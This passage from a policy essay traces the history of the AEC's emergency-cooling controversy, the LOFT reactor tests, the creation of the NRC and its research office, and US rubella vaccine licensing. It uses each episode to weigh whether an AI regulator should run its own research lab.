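As reactors grew, experts could no longer assume that the containment building around a reactor would keep the radioactivity in if the core (the part that holds the fuel) melted. Fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the core can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. A large core gives off more heat than a small one, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. The molten fuel might burn through the pressure vessel and then through the building's concrete floor.

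The advisory committee warned of the danger in 1966, and the AEC appointed a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its October 1967 report acknowledged that containment might fail after a meltdown. The public's protection therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which would flood or spray the core with fresh water before it melted. The task force thought existing systems were reliable enough, but it based that judgment largely on small laboratory experiments.

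Ergen himself had warned that the task force might be too optimistic. Six of its members came from industry, and five from national laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. The regulatory staff agreed that the report overstated what emergency cooling could do. The AEC published the report with a press release that omitted its findings, and withdrew the report's catalogue number, which made it harder to obtain.

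### The delays to LOFT

The AEC planned to get better evidence from LOFT, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, at its reactor testing station in Idaho. LOFT would be a real but fairly small reactor with a heat output of 50 megawatts. Researchers would break one of its pipes to see whether the emergency system kept the core cool. They would first run trials on a much smaller model with an electrically heated core, then on the LOFT equipment without nuclear fuel. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, expected to begin the nuclear tests in May 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected them to start in late 1974.

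Critics usually blame the breeder for this delay, and Walker's short history also reports that the AEC diverted money to it from LOFT and other light-water safety research. AEC spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Milton Shaw ran the division that both developed reactors and managed the safety research. The Vietnam War had squeezed the federal budget, and his superiors and the Joint Committee wanted progress on the breeder. He chose to cut light-water research and spend more on breeder safety, which received $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970. The commissioners supported him.

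In *Containing the Atom*, Walker thinks that tight budgets were not the only reason for LOFT's delay and perhaps not even the main one. The project's funding rose gradually, though so did its costs. Phillips managed it badly and did not recruit enough good engineers. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of the experiment from watching an accident run its course to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards so that a faulty component would not spoil the results. Phillips saw little point in building a reactor to commercial standards when it was meant to undergo an accident. The budget cuts did more obvious harm to other experiments, some of which the AEC suspended or ended.

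The AEC also found it hard to defend safety research to the Bureau of the Budget, which asked why spending should grow when the AEC was already licensing commercial reactors it considered safe. The AEC replied that it had issued construction permits, not operating licences, and that many questions remained. An AI regulator that pays for confirmatory research should expect the same challenge, because every licence it grants can look like proof that it already knows enough.

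### A nine-inch core

In November and December 1970, the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which had taken over most of the work from Phillips, ran four "semiscale" tests on the small model. The researchers heated a nine-inch core with electricity, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. The escaping coolant created high steam pressure in the vessel, which kept the emergency water away from the core. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break as the coolant. The company's first analysis, in February 1971, found little or no cooling.

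The tests did not show that a commercial reactor would behave the same way. A commercial core was 144 inches long, and the channels that directed the water were different. The most important difference was probably the number of loops, the circuits of pipe that carry water to the core and back. The model had only one, which the researchers had broken. A commercial plant had two to four, so if one broke, emergency water might still reach the core through the others.

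The result was still serious, because the engineers' calculations had not predicted it. Designers used such calculations to argue that full-sized systems would work, and nobody had tested a full-sized system in a real accident. A scientist who worked on the experiments felt fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core, but said that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". An AI regulator that trained only small models would face the same limit. Its experiments could show that a licensee's theory was wrong, but not how the licensee's much larger model would behave.

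Meanwhile, researchers at Oak Ridge were doing confirmatory research on the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Tubes that swell can block the water, and tubes that turn brittle can shatter and let the core collapse. Industry experiments had indicated that the tubes would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that swelling could exceed 100 per cent. Manufacturers said the cladding would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees and after thirty-five minutes at 1,950.

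### Secrecy, interim rules and 135 days of hearings

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, asked a group of senior staff to report on emergency cooling within a month. The group's chairman, Price's technical adviser Stephen Hanauer, soon discovered that Idaho Nuclear had dismantled the test model to make way for a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. Hanauer had to learn all this from an official in Shaw's division.

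The AEC kept the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, until two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, asked the White House budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million. One of his senior officials thought the AEC needed another $30 or $40 million.

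On 19 June the AEC issued interim rules, before Hanauer's group had finished its work. More than fifty applications were waiting, and some regions were short of electricity. The Joint Committee was due to open hearings on licensing three days later. President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder in a message to Congress, and his staff worried that a row over reactor safety would damage the plan. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. If its main concern had been technical, it could have waited for more tests.

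The rules were stricter than this history might suggest. After a loss of coolant, the cladding could not exceed 2,300 degrees, and no more than one per cent of it could react with water or steam. Designers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the original coolant was still rushing out would be lost. Some plants would have to run below full power to comply, by an estimated 2 per cent in some cases and 7 or 8 in others. Shaw thought the rules too conservative, but the advisory committee accepted them as a temporary measure.

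They did not restore confidence. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's doubt that the temperature limit would always stop the cladding from becoming brittle. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, called for a halt to new operating licences. In December 1971 the board considering the Indian Point II reactor near New York City decided it lacked enough information to grant a licence. The AEC then held general hearings on emergency cooling, which began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one.

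Walker judges that the technical problems were real but solvable, and that engineers eventually solved them. He thinks hiding the results and then hurrying to reassure everyone harmed the AEC more than the results themselves would have. The secrecy made people doubt the AEC's other safety findings, including the sound ones.

### Starved research that still found the problem

One reading of the dispute is that the AEC was so enthusiastic about the breeder that it underfunded the research its own licensing needed. The regulatory staff depended on Shaw's division for evidence but had no power over its budget. The staff and the advisory committee both wanted a study of reactors that could survive a meltdown even if emergency cooling failed, but Shaw ignored them. His division did not always tell the staff what projects would cost or when they would finish. Although the regulators worked for the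 same agency as the builders, they could not count on getting the information or experiments they wanted.

On the other reading, the AEC's laboratories deserve credit for finding the problem. Manufacturers told the AEC that their designs were "adequately safe without further major R&D" and complained that it spent too much time on improbable accidents. They did some safety research and shared the cost of some AEC projects, but they resisted paying for more. If the AEC had reviewed only paperwork and licensees' data, it might have kept trusting calculations that the semiscale tests called into question.

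Both readings are right. Together, they make the AEC's record a much stronger case for giving a regulator its own research, with a budget that the developers cannot divert, than for keeping the regulator at the frontier of development. An electrically heated model and some experiments on metal tubes exposed the problem. A safety research lab could have done that work, which did not come from developing breeders or making plutonium. The earlier warning about containment came from a committee with no laboratory of its own.

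One complication is that LOFT was a working reactor, because some questions about emergency cooling could not be answered without one. An AI safety lab might likewise sometimes have to train fairly large models, even if it stayed below the frontier. Another is that the researchers in Idaho and at Oak Ridge worked at sites where the AEC had developed and run reactors for years, and that experience may have helped them design good tests. Walker's histories do not show how well they would have done without it.

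### Promotion, attachment and the missing competitor

Of the three conflicts of interest, the duty to promote nuclear power had the clearest effect on the AEC's decisions. It explains the Detroit permit almost by itself, since Vance gave the importance of the programme as his reason. It also influenced decisions in which no reactor design was at stake. In the late 1960s environmentalists wanted the AEC to limit the warm water that nuclear plants released into rivers and lakes. The AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation hazards, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to let it regulate warm water too, the AEC opposed their bills unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would otherwise lose business to those plants.

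The AEC's attachment to the breeder reactor is harder to separate from its promotion of nuclear power, because it sincerely believed that breeders would give the country almost unlimited fuel. The research budget is the best evidence of that attachment. Although the AEC had a duty to promote nuclear power in general, and utilities were buying light-water reactors, it took money from light-water safety research to spend on the breeder.

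The AEC kept licensing light-water reactors while neglecting the research that would have tested them. Its attachment to the breeder left it knowing less about its licensees, and probably made it easier on them than it would otherwise have been. A converted MAGIC might instead treat other designs harshly. But an AI regulator absorbed in its own architecture could also repeat the AEC's mistake and let other developers' models through because its best people were busy elsewhere.

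The AEC showed little sign of commercial rivalry with its licensees. It wanted private companies to build power stations, and Strauss had fought the bill that would have made the AEC build six itself. Each new private reactor was a success for the AEC, so it had no reason to hold its licensees back. Companies complained to it constantly, but in Walker's histories they complain about delays, cost and excessive caution, not about the AEC favouring its own reactors or passing their secrets to its laboratories. A regulator that sold access to its own frontier models could gain by holding its licensees back, and the AEC's history gives almost no guidance on how such a regulator would behave.

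The AEC's regulatory staff were overworked, which makes its record harder to interpret. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The average construction permit review went from about a year to more than eighteen months. Any regulator would have struggled under that load, whether or not it also ran a laboratory, and some of the AEC's clumsiness in the spring of 1971 may have come from exhaustion. But overwork cannot explain the Detroit permit, which the AEC granted when applications were few. It also does not explain the research budget, because Shaw's division did not process licences. The AEC had also helped to cause the surge in applications by promoting reactors so successfully.

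### Schlesinger's attempt at reform

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had taken far too narrow a view of its duties under a new environmental law. Seaborg resigned the same month after ten years as chairman, and Nixon replaced him with James Schlesinger, an official from the budget office. Schlesinger and the other commissioners decided not to appeal the ruling. On 20 October he told an industry audience in Bal Harbour, Florida, that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles. He said the AEC had been right to protect nuclear power in its early years, but the industry was now nearly mature, and the AEC should act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest".

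Schlesinger also reorganised the regulatory staff and hired more people. Many environmentalists liked what they heard. But the AEC still had to promote nuclear power, and the same five commissioners remained responsible for weapons, the breeder reactor and licensing. Arguments over emergency cooling continued, and in 1972 the AEC's plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine collapsed after the state geologist and other scientists questioned the site. Schlesinger left in January 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency. In about a year and a half as chairman, he had changed the AEC's tone and accepted an unwelcome court ruling, but he could not persuade its critics that it would judge impartially a technology it was still developing.

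### Why Congress split the agency

Congress finally separated the two roles in 1974. According to *Atomic Fission*, the official history of the break-up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October. The Act divided the AEC into the NRC, which would regulate, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The two agencies began work on 19 January 1975. In a Department of Energy article about the book (2025), Boyle, the department's chief historian, attributes the AEC's abolition to "various factors".

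By the early 1970s critics of the AEC's conflict of interest were comparing the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse, and its handling of emergency cooling had strengthened their case. But in Walker's account, the idea of separate agencies became more urgent after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

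Critics hoped for a stricter regulator, while many supporters hoped for a quicker one. The stated purpose of the bill that became the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* was "more efficient management" of the functions it reorganised. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House memorandum to Ford, names Holifield as the bill's sponsor. He had once wanted the AEC to build six power plants and had long championed the breeder reactor. His sponsorship suggests that supporters of nuclear power had come to see the combined agency as a liability. It does not show that Congress had studied the AEC's licensing decisions and found them biased.

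Regulation had been a small part of the AEC, and the division of staff reflected this. The development agency received 6,320 employees and the NRC 1,970. The development agency also took responsibility for the national laboratories, so the new regulator lost direct control of the people who had found the cooling problem.

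## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: research without building reactors

The NRC opened in January 1975 with a research office and authority over every commercial power reactor in the United States, but no reactors of its own to develop. Of all the bodies that regulate a dangerous technology, it comes closest to the safety research lab. It has worked this way for more than fifty years, although it has done much of its research in a developer's laboratories.

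### What the law gave the research office

The Energy Reorganization Act created the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which recommends the studies the NRC needs for licensing and regulation and can carry them out or pay others to do so. The Act transferred Atomic Energy Commission staff to the office for research the Act calls "confirmatory assessment". In 1977 Congress slightly widened the office's job by telling the NRC to plan projects for developing better safety systems.

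The Act also requires the energy department and every other federal agency to help the NRC set research priorities and to supply the research it asks for, at the NRC's expense. The department must also give the NRC the information and physical access it needs to build up expertise. The NRC was in a better position than the AEC's regulatory staff had been, because it had its own research budget and a legal claim on the laboratories. But the energy department still employed the laboratories' managers and decided which buildings to keep open.

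An AI regulator without a frontier lab would need a similar clause. The clause could require licensees and public computing centres to run the regulator's experiments at cost, so the regulator could use the largest computers without owning them.

### How the NRC checks a safety analysis

An applicant for a reactor licence submits a safety analysis. For each accident on an agreed list, the applicant uses a computer code (a program that models the flow of heat and water) to calculate what the reactor would do, and argues that temperatures and pressures would stay within the limits. NRC reviewers examine the assumptions and pick out the accidents where a mistake would matter most. They then build their own model of the plant, usually in a different code, and simulate those accidents.

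If the two answers agree, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one company's program. If they differ, the reviewers look for the cause, which may be a harmless difference in the inputs or a physical process that one program models incorrectly. They send the applicant written questions, and the applicant may correct its calculation, run a new test or change the design. If doubts remain, the NRC can refuse the application, attach a condition or leave the question for a later stage. When it certified NuScale's small water-cooled reactor in 2023, it left three matters open, including whether oscillating flow could damage the steam generators, and required later applicants to settle them.

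Two codes can also share a mistake, especially if their developers learned from the same experiments. The research office therefore pays for experiments that test the codes. The most ambitious was LOFT, the small reactor in Idaho that the AEC had planned and repeatedly delayed.

### What LOFT found

The LOFT reactor was built for accident tests, and nobody hoped to sell its design. It produced less than a sixtieth as much heat as a large commercial reactor. A contractor, EG&G Idaho, operated it for the NRC at the energy department's Idaho laboratory, and it ran its first nuclear test in December 1978.

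*Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) describes the second nuclear test, on 12 May 1979. The operators brought the core to conditions typical of a commercial reactor at normal power, then opened valves to imitate a complete break in one of the large pipes that carry water to the core. The cladding on the hottest fuel reached 914 kelvin (about 1,185°F) after five seconds, below the 2,200°F that the NRC's rules allowed. Emergency water began to flow at 14 seconds and had refilled the core by 55 seconds. Reeder believed that no fuel rod was damaged.

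Several teams calculated the peak temperature with different codes. Most results were about 90 to 215 degrees too high. A deliberately pessimistic package that NRC staff used for licensing was more than 1,000 degrees too high, while one developmental code was about 10 degrees too low. For licensing, it is safer to overestimate the temperature. But Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, found that the codes had missed a sudden cooling of the hot cladding in both nuclear tests, about eight seconds after the break and before any emergency water arrived. A change in the flow out of the broken pipe had pushed some of the reactor's own water back through the core.

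The analysts adjusted one model until it reproduced this cooling in the first test, then used it to predict the second. The adjusted model came closer to the peak temperature but again missed the sudden cooling. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it refined a safety test on one developer's model until the test gave the right answer, then trusted that test on the next model.

The temperature sensors were another possible source of error, because they stuck out from the fuel rods and might have cooled them like fins. Researchers checked this in other facilities, and Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, concluded that the early cooling was real, though the sensors had lowered the peak temperature. In a harsher test in June 1982, researchers prevented the early cooling by stopping the pumps within a second of the break, and also delayed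 the emergency water. The cladding reached 1,078 kelvin, about 1,480 degrees Fahrenheit, and EG&G Idaho detected no damage to the core.

The LOFT tests also answered the question raised by the semiscale tests, in which most of the emergency water had escaped through the break. Modro and colleagues report that only a small part escaped in LOFT, which had an intact loop as well as a broken one. LOFT completed 44 experiments over nine years, the later ones with money from a consortium of ten countries. The last, in July 1985, deliberately wrecked some of the reactor's fuel. In 1989, the newer codes still calculated the early cooling poorly.

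The NRC needed a reactor for its research, but it was a scale model of its licensees' reactors, and there was no programme to promote it. The equivalent for AI might be a medium-sized model that the regulator trained by its licensees' usual methods. Perhaps the regulator would plant known faults in it to see whether the standard tests found them. Staff would have little reason to defend such a model.

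### The accident that came first

On 28 March 1979, between LOFT's first two nuclear tests, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that stuck open. About half the core melted. LOFT had been preparing for sudden breaks in the largest pipes, the danger that had dominated the AEC's hearings, but this was a slow leak. The operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency water, because the gauge on the pressurizer (the tank that controls the pressure) made the system look full.

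The NRC quickly redirected the programme. On 31 May the LOFT team opened the relief valve on their own reactor, with almost no heat coming from the core. They left the data unprocessed for three weeks so that the people running the codes could not adjust their predictions to fit. Leach and Linebarger report that the pressurizer filled once water began to boil elsewhere in the system, and that its gauge read too high. None of the codes correctly predicted the later part of the pressure record, and Leach and Linebarger judged that codes for small leaks lagged behind those for large breaks. When LOFT ran a small-break test in February 1980 with the core producing nuclear heat, the results were reasonably consistent with the predictions, according to EG&G Idaho's *Quick Look Report for LOFT LOCE L3-2* (1980).

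A regulator with a working test reactor could therefore investigate an unexpected accident within about two months. But its earlier research had focused on an old dispute and neglected a more likely kind of accident. Building commercial reactors would probably not have corrected this. Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the Three Mile Island reactor, knew that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 but had not clearly warned other operators. The useful information came from an operating plant, and someone had to notice it and pass it on.

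According to President Carter's March 1980 message to Congress, reprinted with the Act, investigators thought the NRC relied too heavily on licensing and paid too little attention to plants once they were running. One study that the NRC had paid for described offices run as "independent fiefdoms". The presidential commission on the accident also thought that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC, five years after the split. Many of the staff had come from the AEC, and moving to a new agency had not immediately changed how they thought.

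### Laboratories that belong to a developer

The NRC's experiments and codes have come largely from the national laboratories, which the energy department has owned since 1977. The department also develops reactors, helps companies develop them, and sometimes needs an NRC licence. Some of the NRC's evidence about reactors therefore comes from people whose main customer wants those reactors to succeed.

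Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find out whether a contractor has other interests that could bias its work. If the NRC wants to hire a contractor despite a conflict of interest, it must justify a waiver and limit the conflict as far as it can. NRC staff (1999) warned that the agency might run out of suitable contractors. The agency was reviewing applications from the energy department and running a pilot programme to regulate some of the department's sites. The more it regulated the department, the harder it would be to find contractors without a conflict to do its research.

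NRC commissioners chose to keep using waivers, monitor their number, and ask Congress for a more flexible rule on laboratory work if it grew. Under an NRC directive (2017), the agency's senior career manager approves these waivers. An earlier version required that manager to notify the commissioners first and wait at least five working days before deciding. Requiring the manager's approval makes someone senior responsible for the waivers, but it doesn't create an alternative supplier.

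The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2010 *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* found that the agency was following the conflict-of-interest rules, but that each office managed its own agreements with the laboratories, with little involvement from the others. It recommended that offices look for commercial suppliers first, record why they had chosen a department laboratory, and have someone independent check the reasons. The NRC complied with the rules by identifying its conflicts and handling them as the law requires. The conflicts remain, and some of the laboratories' equipment has no commercial substitute.

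The NRC can reduce the problem by having one laboratory check another's work. It paid Sandia National Laboratories to test RELAP5, a code written at a laboratory in Idaho, against a LOFT experiment. Sandia's analysts found that the code correctly predicted the pressure, the flow from the break and the peak temperature early in the accident, but had trouble predicting how the pumps slowed down and how water cleared from a bend in the pipes. They had less reason than the code's developers to overlook its faults. But both laboratories had the same owner, so the check guarded better against pride in a particular code than against a shared wish to see nuclear power do well.

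The NRC also pays for research at universities. A 2025 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency was not managing some of its research grants effectively. Research staff had taken on a grants officer's duties without being appointed to the role, nobody had checked the documents behind equipment purchases, and the agency had no public collection of final reports. A regulator that pays others to do research must manage that spending well, which takes a different skill from doing research and is easy to neglect.

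### Reactors without water

Confirmatory research follows what licensees build, and for decades they built reactors cooled by ordinary water, so the NRC's codes, experiments and staff came to specialise in them. The agency had some experience with other kinds. The Act gave it authority over the energy department's demonstration breeders, and its staff reviewed one planned for Clinch River, Tennessee, until Congress stopped funding it in 1983. By the time companies began proposing new reactors cooled by molten salt, liquid sodium or helium, most of the people with that experience had presumably retired.

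In the late 2010s the NRC began to rebuild this expertise. Specialists from Oak Ridge taught its staff about molten-salt reactors. The NRC also needed computer codes for coolants that behave very differently from water. It mostly adopted codes that the energy department's laboratories had already written, which was cheaper and faster than starting again, and combined them with some of its own in a package called BlueCRAB. But the laboratories also write such codes to help developers. Kairos Power, a company in California, based its own safety calculations on a version of SAM, an Argonne National Laboratory code that is also in BlueCRAB. When an applicant and its regulator get the same answer from closely related codes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be if the codes were independent.

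The NRC's unfamiliarity with these designs has not always made it slow. It accepted Kairos's application to build Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, in November 2021 and granted the construction permit in December 2023. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commissioners approved construction the following March. The staff had spent about 41 months on NuScale's water-cooled design, but that review covered more, because NuScale wanted approval of a complete design, while a construction permit leaves many questions for the operating licence. In January 2022, after nearly two years, the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, another developer of small fast reactors, because the company had not supplied enough information.

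The NRC's expertise did narrow, but it was able to rebuild enough within a few years to issue permits, because laboratories owned by a developer had kept the knowledge. An AI regulator that closed its own lab would find it much harder to catch up if the only people who understood a new architecture worked for the company applying to use it. The regulator would do better to fund some research on designs that nobody has yet asked to license.

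### Does separation make a regulator too cautious?

Critics of the NRC often argue that separating it from development gave it the wrong incentives, because people blame the regulator when a reactor has an accident, but rarely when a good reactor is never built. They argue that an agency that also had to produce electricity would have to care about both. President Trump made a similar complaint in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, though he criticised the NRC's attitude more than the split. The order says the NRC has guarded against remote risks without enough regard for the harm its caution does, and that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial service.

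LOFT's history gives the critics some support. In 1979 Leach and Linebarger applied the model that best matched their first test to Zion, a large commercial plant in Illinois. They concluded that the NRC's emergency cooling rules contained much more safety margin than anyone had thought, and sent this result to the licensing staff. The NRC did not amend the rule to allow more realistic calculations until 1988. Some delay was reasonable, since the same model had just failed to predict the early cooling in the second test, but nine years is a long time to keep a rule that the regulator's own research suggested was too strict. Still, the NRC did relax the rule, and its research helped show that this was safe.

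The count of reactors is weaker evidence. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, borrowing became expensive, and utilities cancelled many plants they had ordered. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors. Companies finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the lack of a licence did not stop the other twelve. A critic can fairly answer that strict rules also raise construction costs and that the prospect of a long review discourages applications. But the AEC's reviews had already grown much longer while it was still promoting nuclear power, so the split cannot explain all of the delay.

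If the NRC is too cautious, Congress can change its duties without giving it reactors to build. It did this in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. The new statement refers to "enabling" the safe use of the technology, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) now describes the agency as one that enables and regulates. This restores a mild version of the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power, but the NRC still has no reactor of its own to favor.

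### Pressure from the government

Executive Order 14300 goes further by setting an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and requiring the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. It also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that questioned the Detroit breeder in 1956, to the minimum the law requires. The NRC must provide a faster route to approval for designs that the energy or defence department has already tested, and concentrate on risks those tests did not cover.

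A companion order has the energy department approve certain test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Together, the two orders partly reverse the 1974 separation of promotion from regulation. A department that promotes reactors judges whether the first one is safe, and the NRC is told not to repeat much of that work when the company wants to sell more. The early tests may be good, but confirmatory research is most valuable when the people who did the first analysis wanted a particular answer, and the NRC's instructions discourage it in this case.

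The President also dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a reason. The Act allows removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Being separate from a developer therefore gave the NRC limited protection from a government that wanted more reactors quickly. Member states with a stake in a leading AI developer could put the same pressure on an international AI regulator, even if the regulator had sold its own laboratory years before.

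The NRC Office of the Inspector General put reforming regulation while "ensuring regulatory integrity" first among the agency's management challenges for fiscal year 2026. The office's own capacity to monitor the reform may have shrunk. It issued 13 audit and evaluation reports in the six months to September 2025 and 4 in the next six, when it described its resources as constrained (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). Both figures include its work on a second, smaller nuclear agency, and a small office's output can vary a lot between half-years.

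It is too early to tell whether the faster reviews are worse. TerraPower's may have taken 18 months because the staff had prepared well, or because they asked fewer questions. The NRC could make this easier to judge by publishing, for each new design, which of the applicant's calculations its staff repeated, whose code they used and what changed as a result.

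## US vaccine regulation: licensing products based on the regulator's own invention

A regulator that does research but has no product to sell, like the NRC, can still become attached to what it invents. In 1969 the US vaccine regulator licensed rubella vaccines that companies had made from a virus its own scientists had weakened. One of those scientists was in charge nine years later, when the regulator approved the rival vaccine that replaced the earlier ones.

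The regulator in 1969 was the Division of Biologics Standards, part of the government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *The History, Present and Future of Allergen Standardization* traces US vaccine regulation to the Public Health Service's Hygienic Laboratory, which became the NIH in 1930 and regulated vaccines through the Division from 1955. By May 1971 there were 263 licensed products, and the Division had an annual budget of $8.8 million. It could demand samples and test results from each batch, or "lot", of vaccine and repeat the tests in its own laboratories before releasing the lot. Its scientists also did original research, but the Division sold no vaccines.

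### The Division's rubella strain

Rubella, or German measles, is usually mild, but in early pregnancy it can kill the fetus or leave the child deaf, blind or disabled. An epidemic in 1964–65 infected an estimated 12.5 million Americans and harmed about 20,000 babies before birth, according to *Past as Prologue*, an article on the lessons of rubella vaccination.

Paul Parkman had helped discover the rubella virus as an army doctor. In the Office of NIH History's *Dr. Paul Parkman Interview* (2005), he recalled that the Division thought somebody would probably develop a rubella vaccine and hired him so that it would have an expert on staff by then. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted their Authority to prepare for new developments in the same way. Parkman worked under Harry Meyer, who had run measles vaccine trials in West Africa.

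Parkman and Meyer weakened the virus by growing it in a long series of cell cultures. After 77 rounds, or "passages", it still produced immunity but no longer caused the disease. They called this strain HPV-77, for "high-passage virus". In 1965 they began testing it at an Arkansas institution for children with intellectual disabilities, where they could isolate the children in case the virus spread. It did not spread, and the children developed antibodies. They also tried weakening the virus further, but at 150 passages it failed to immunise some of the children.

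Parkman patented the virus but said he made no money from it, because he and his colleagues wanted everyone to have it. He sent it to all the manufacturers of biological products and showed them how to use it. At Merck, Maurice Hilleman adapted it to duck embryo cells, while another company used dog kidney cells. The Division licensed the first rubella vaccine in June 1969, according to the National Library of Medicine. It also licensed one from Smith, Kline & French, which used a different strain, Cendehill, grown in rabbit kidney cells.

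### A rival grown in human cells

Stanley Plotkin, a researcher at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, had developed another strain, RA 27/3, which he grew in WI-38, a line of human cells derived from the lung tissue of one aborted fetus. RA 27/3 had a European licence by 1970. The US regulator accepted it on 15 September 1978, in a letter to Merck now filed with Hilleman's *Clinical Investigative Studies of Combined Live Measles-Mumps-Rubella (RA 27/3) Virus Vaccine* (1978). Many histories give the date as 1979, which, according to the Military Infectious Diseases Research Program, is when Merck began using the strain in its product.

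Weibel, Villarejos and colleagues (1980), in *Clinical and Laboratory Studies of Live Attenuated RA 27/3 and HPV 77-DE*, compared RA 27/3 with Merck's duck-cell version of HPV-77 in people with no prior rubella antibodies.

| | RA 27/3 | HPV-77 (duck cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Children who developed antibodies | 153 of 153 | 152 of 156 |
| Average antibody level in children | 153 | 81 |
| Women who developed antibodies | 98 of 99 | 85 of 94 |
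| Average antibody level in women | 84 | 35 |
| Women who developed arthritis | 4 of 105 | 13 of 96 |

RA 27/3 caused more rashes and swollen glands, but these were mild. The arthritis lasted twelve days at most, and no child had it. Hilleman co-wrote the paper, and Merck had switched to RA 27/3 by the time it appeared, so the company had some interest in the result. Other evidence supports the result, however. *Past as Prologue* reports that RA 27/3 produced antibody levels two to four times as high in eight comparative studies. During outbreaks it protected more than 95 per cent of recipients, against 65 to 94 per cent for the duck-cell vaccine.

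The Division did not have most of this evidence in June 1969, but by about 1973 the regulator had good reason to want RA 27/3. The studies that Weibel and colleagues cite for its better protection against reinfection date from 1970 to 1973. Weibel and colleagues doubted that this advantage mattered much, because reinfection causes no symptoms and immune women do not pass the virus to the fetus. HPV-77 was a good vaccine, and the United States had no major rubella epidemic after its introduction. The main harm from the delay was that American women kept receiving a vaccine that worked less often and was more likely to give them sore joints.

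### Attachment or caution?

It is easy to argue that the regulator favored its own vaccine. Two of HPV-77's inventors, Meyer and Parkman, worked for the agency that licensed it, and a better vaccine, RA 27/3, reached Americans eight or nine years after it reached Europeans. Meyer ran the regulator when it approved RA 27/3. Parkman became his deputy and took over as head of biologics regulation after Meyer retired in 1987.

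The other explanation is that American regulators were sincerely worried about human cells, an issue on which cautious scientists could have disagreed. A human cell line might turn cancerous or carry an undetected human virus, and a vaccine grown in it could endanger millions of healthy children. But before any rubella vaccine was licensed in the US, Plotkin warned that the monkey kidney cells used for some HPV-77 might also contain dangerous viruses, according to Time's *Infectious Diseases Rubella Vaccines*. He argued that human cells were safer because they were free of animal viruses.

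The Cendehill licence is evidence against the crudest charge, that the Division was protecting its own strain. A regulator with that aim would have obstructed Cendehill too, whereas one that distrusted human cells would have licensed it. But the licence is also consistent with a milder self-preference. Cendehill's makers had weakened the virus in animal cells, as Parkman and Meyer had, so the Division may have been attached to that method more than to its own strain.

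The dates also weaken the charge. The reference numbers on the 1978 letter begin with 76 and 77, which suggests that Merck applied in those years. Hilleman sent the regulator a summary of the RA 27/3 trials in January 1978, and approval followed eight months later. Merck therefore seems to have spent most of the delay selling HPV-77 without asking to replace it. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a political publication and a weak source for medical history, credits Yale virologist Dorothy Horstmann with changing Hilleman's mind through her comparative field studies, and Merck's submission lists her among its investigators. If the story is right, an outside scientist and a manufacturer ended the delay. The regulator could still be responsible for some of it, since companies may have held back because they expected a refusal.

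Meyer's name on the approval letter suggests that he could accept the loss of his own strain. The evidence would be stronger if a manufacturer had opposed the change, but by 1978 Merck, which made an HPV-77 vaccine, was itself asking for it.

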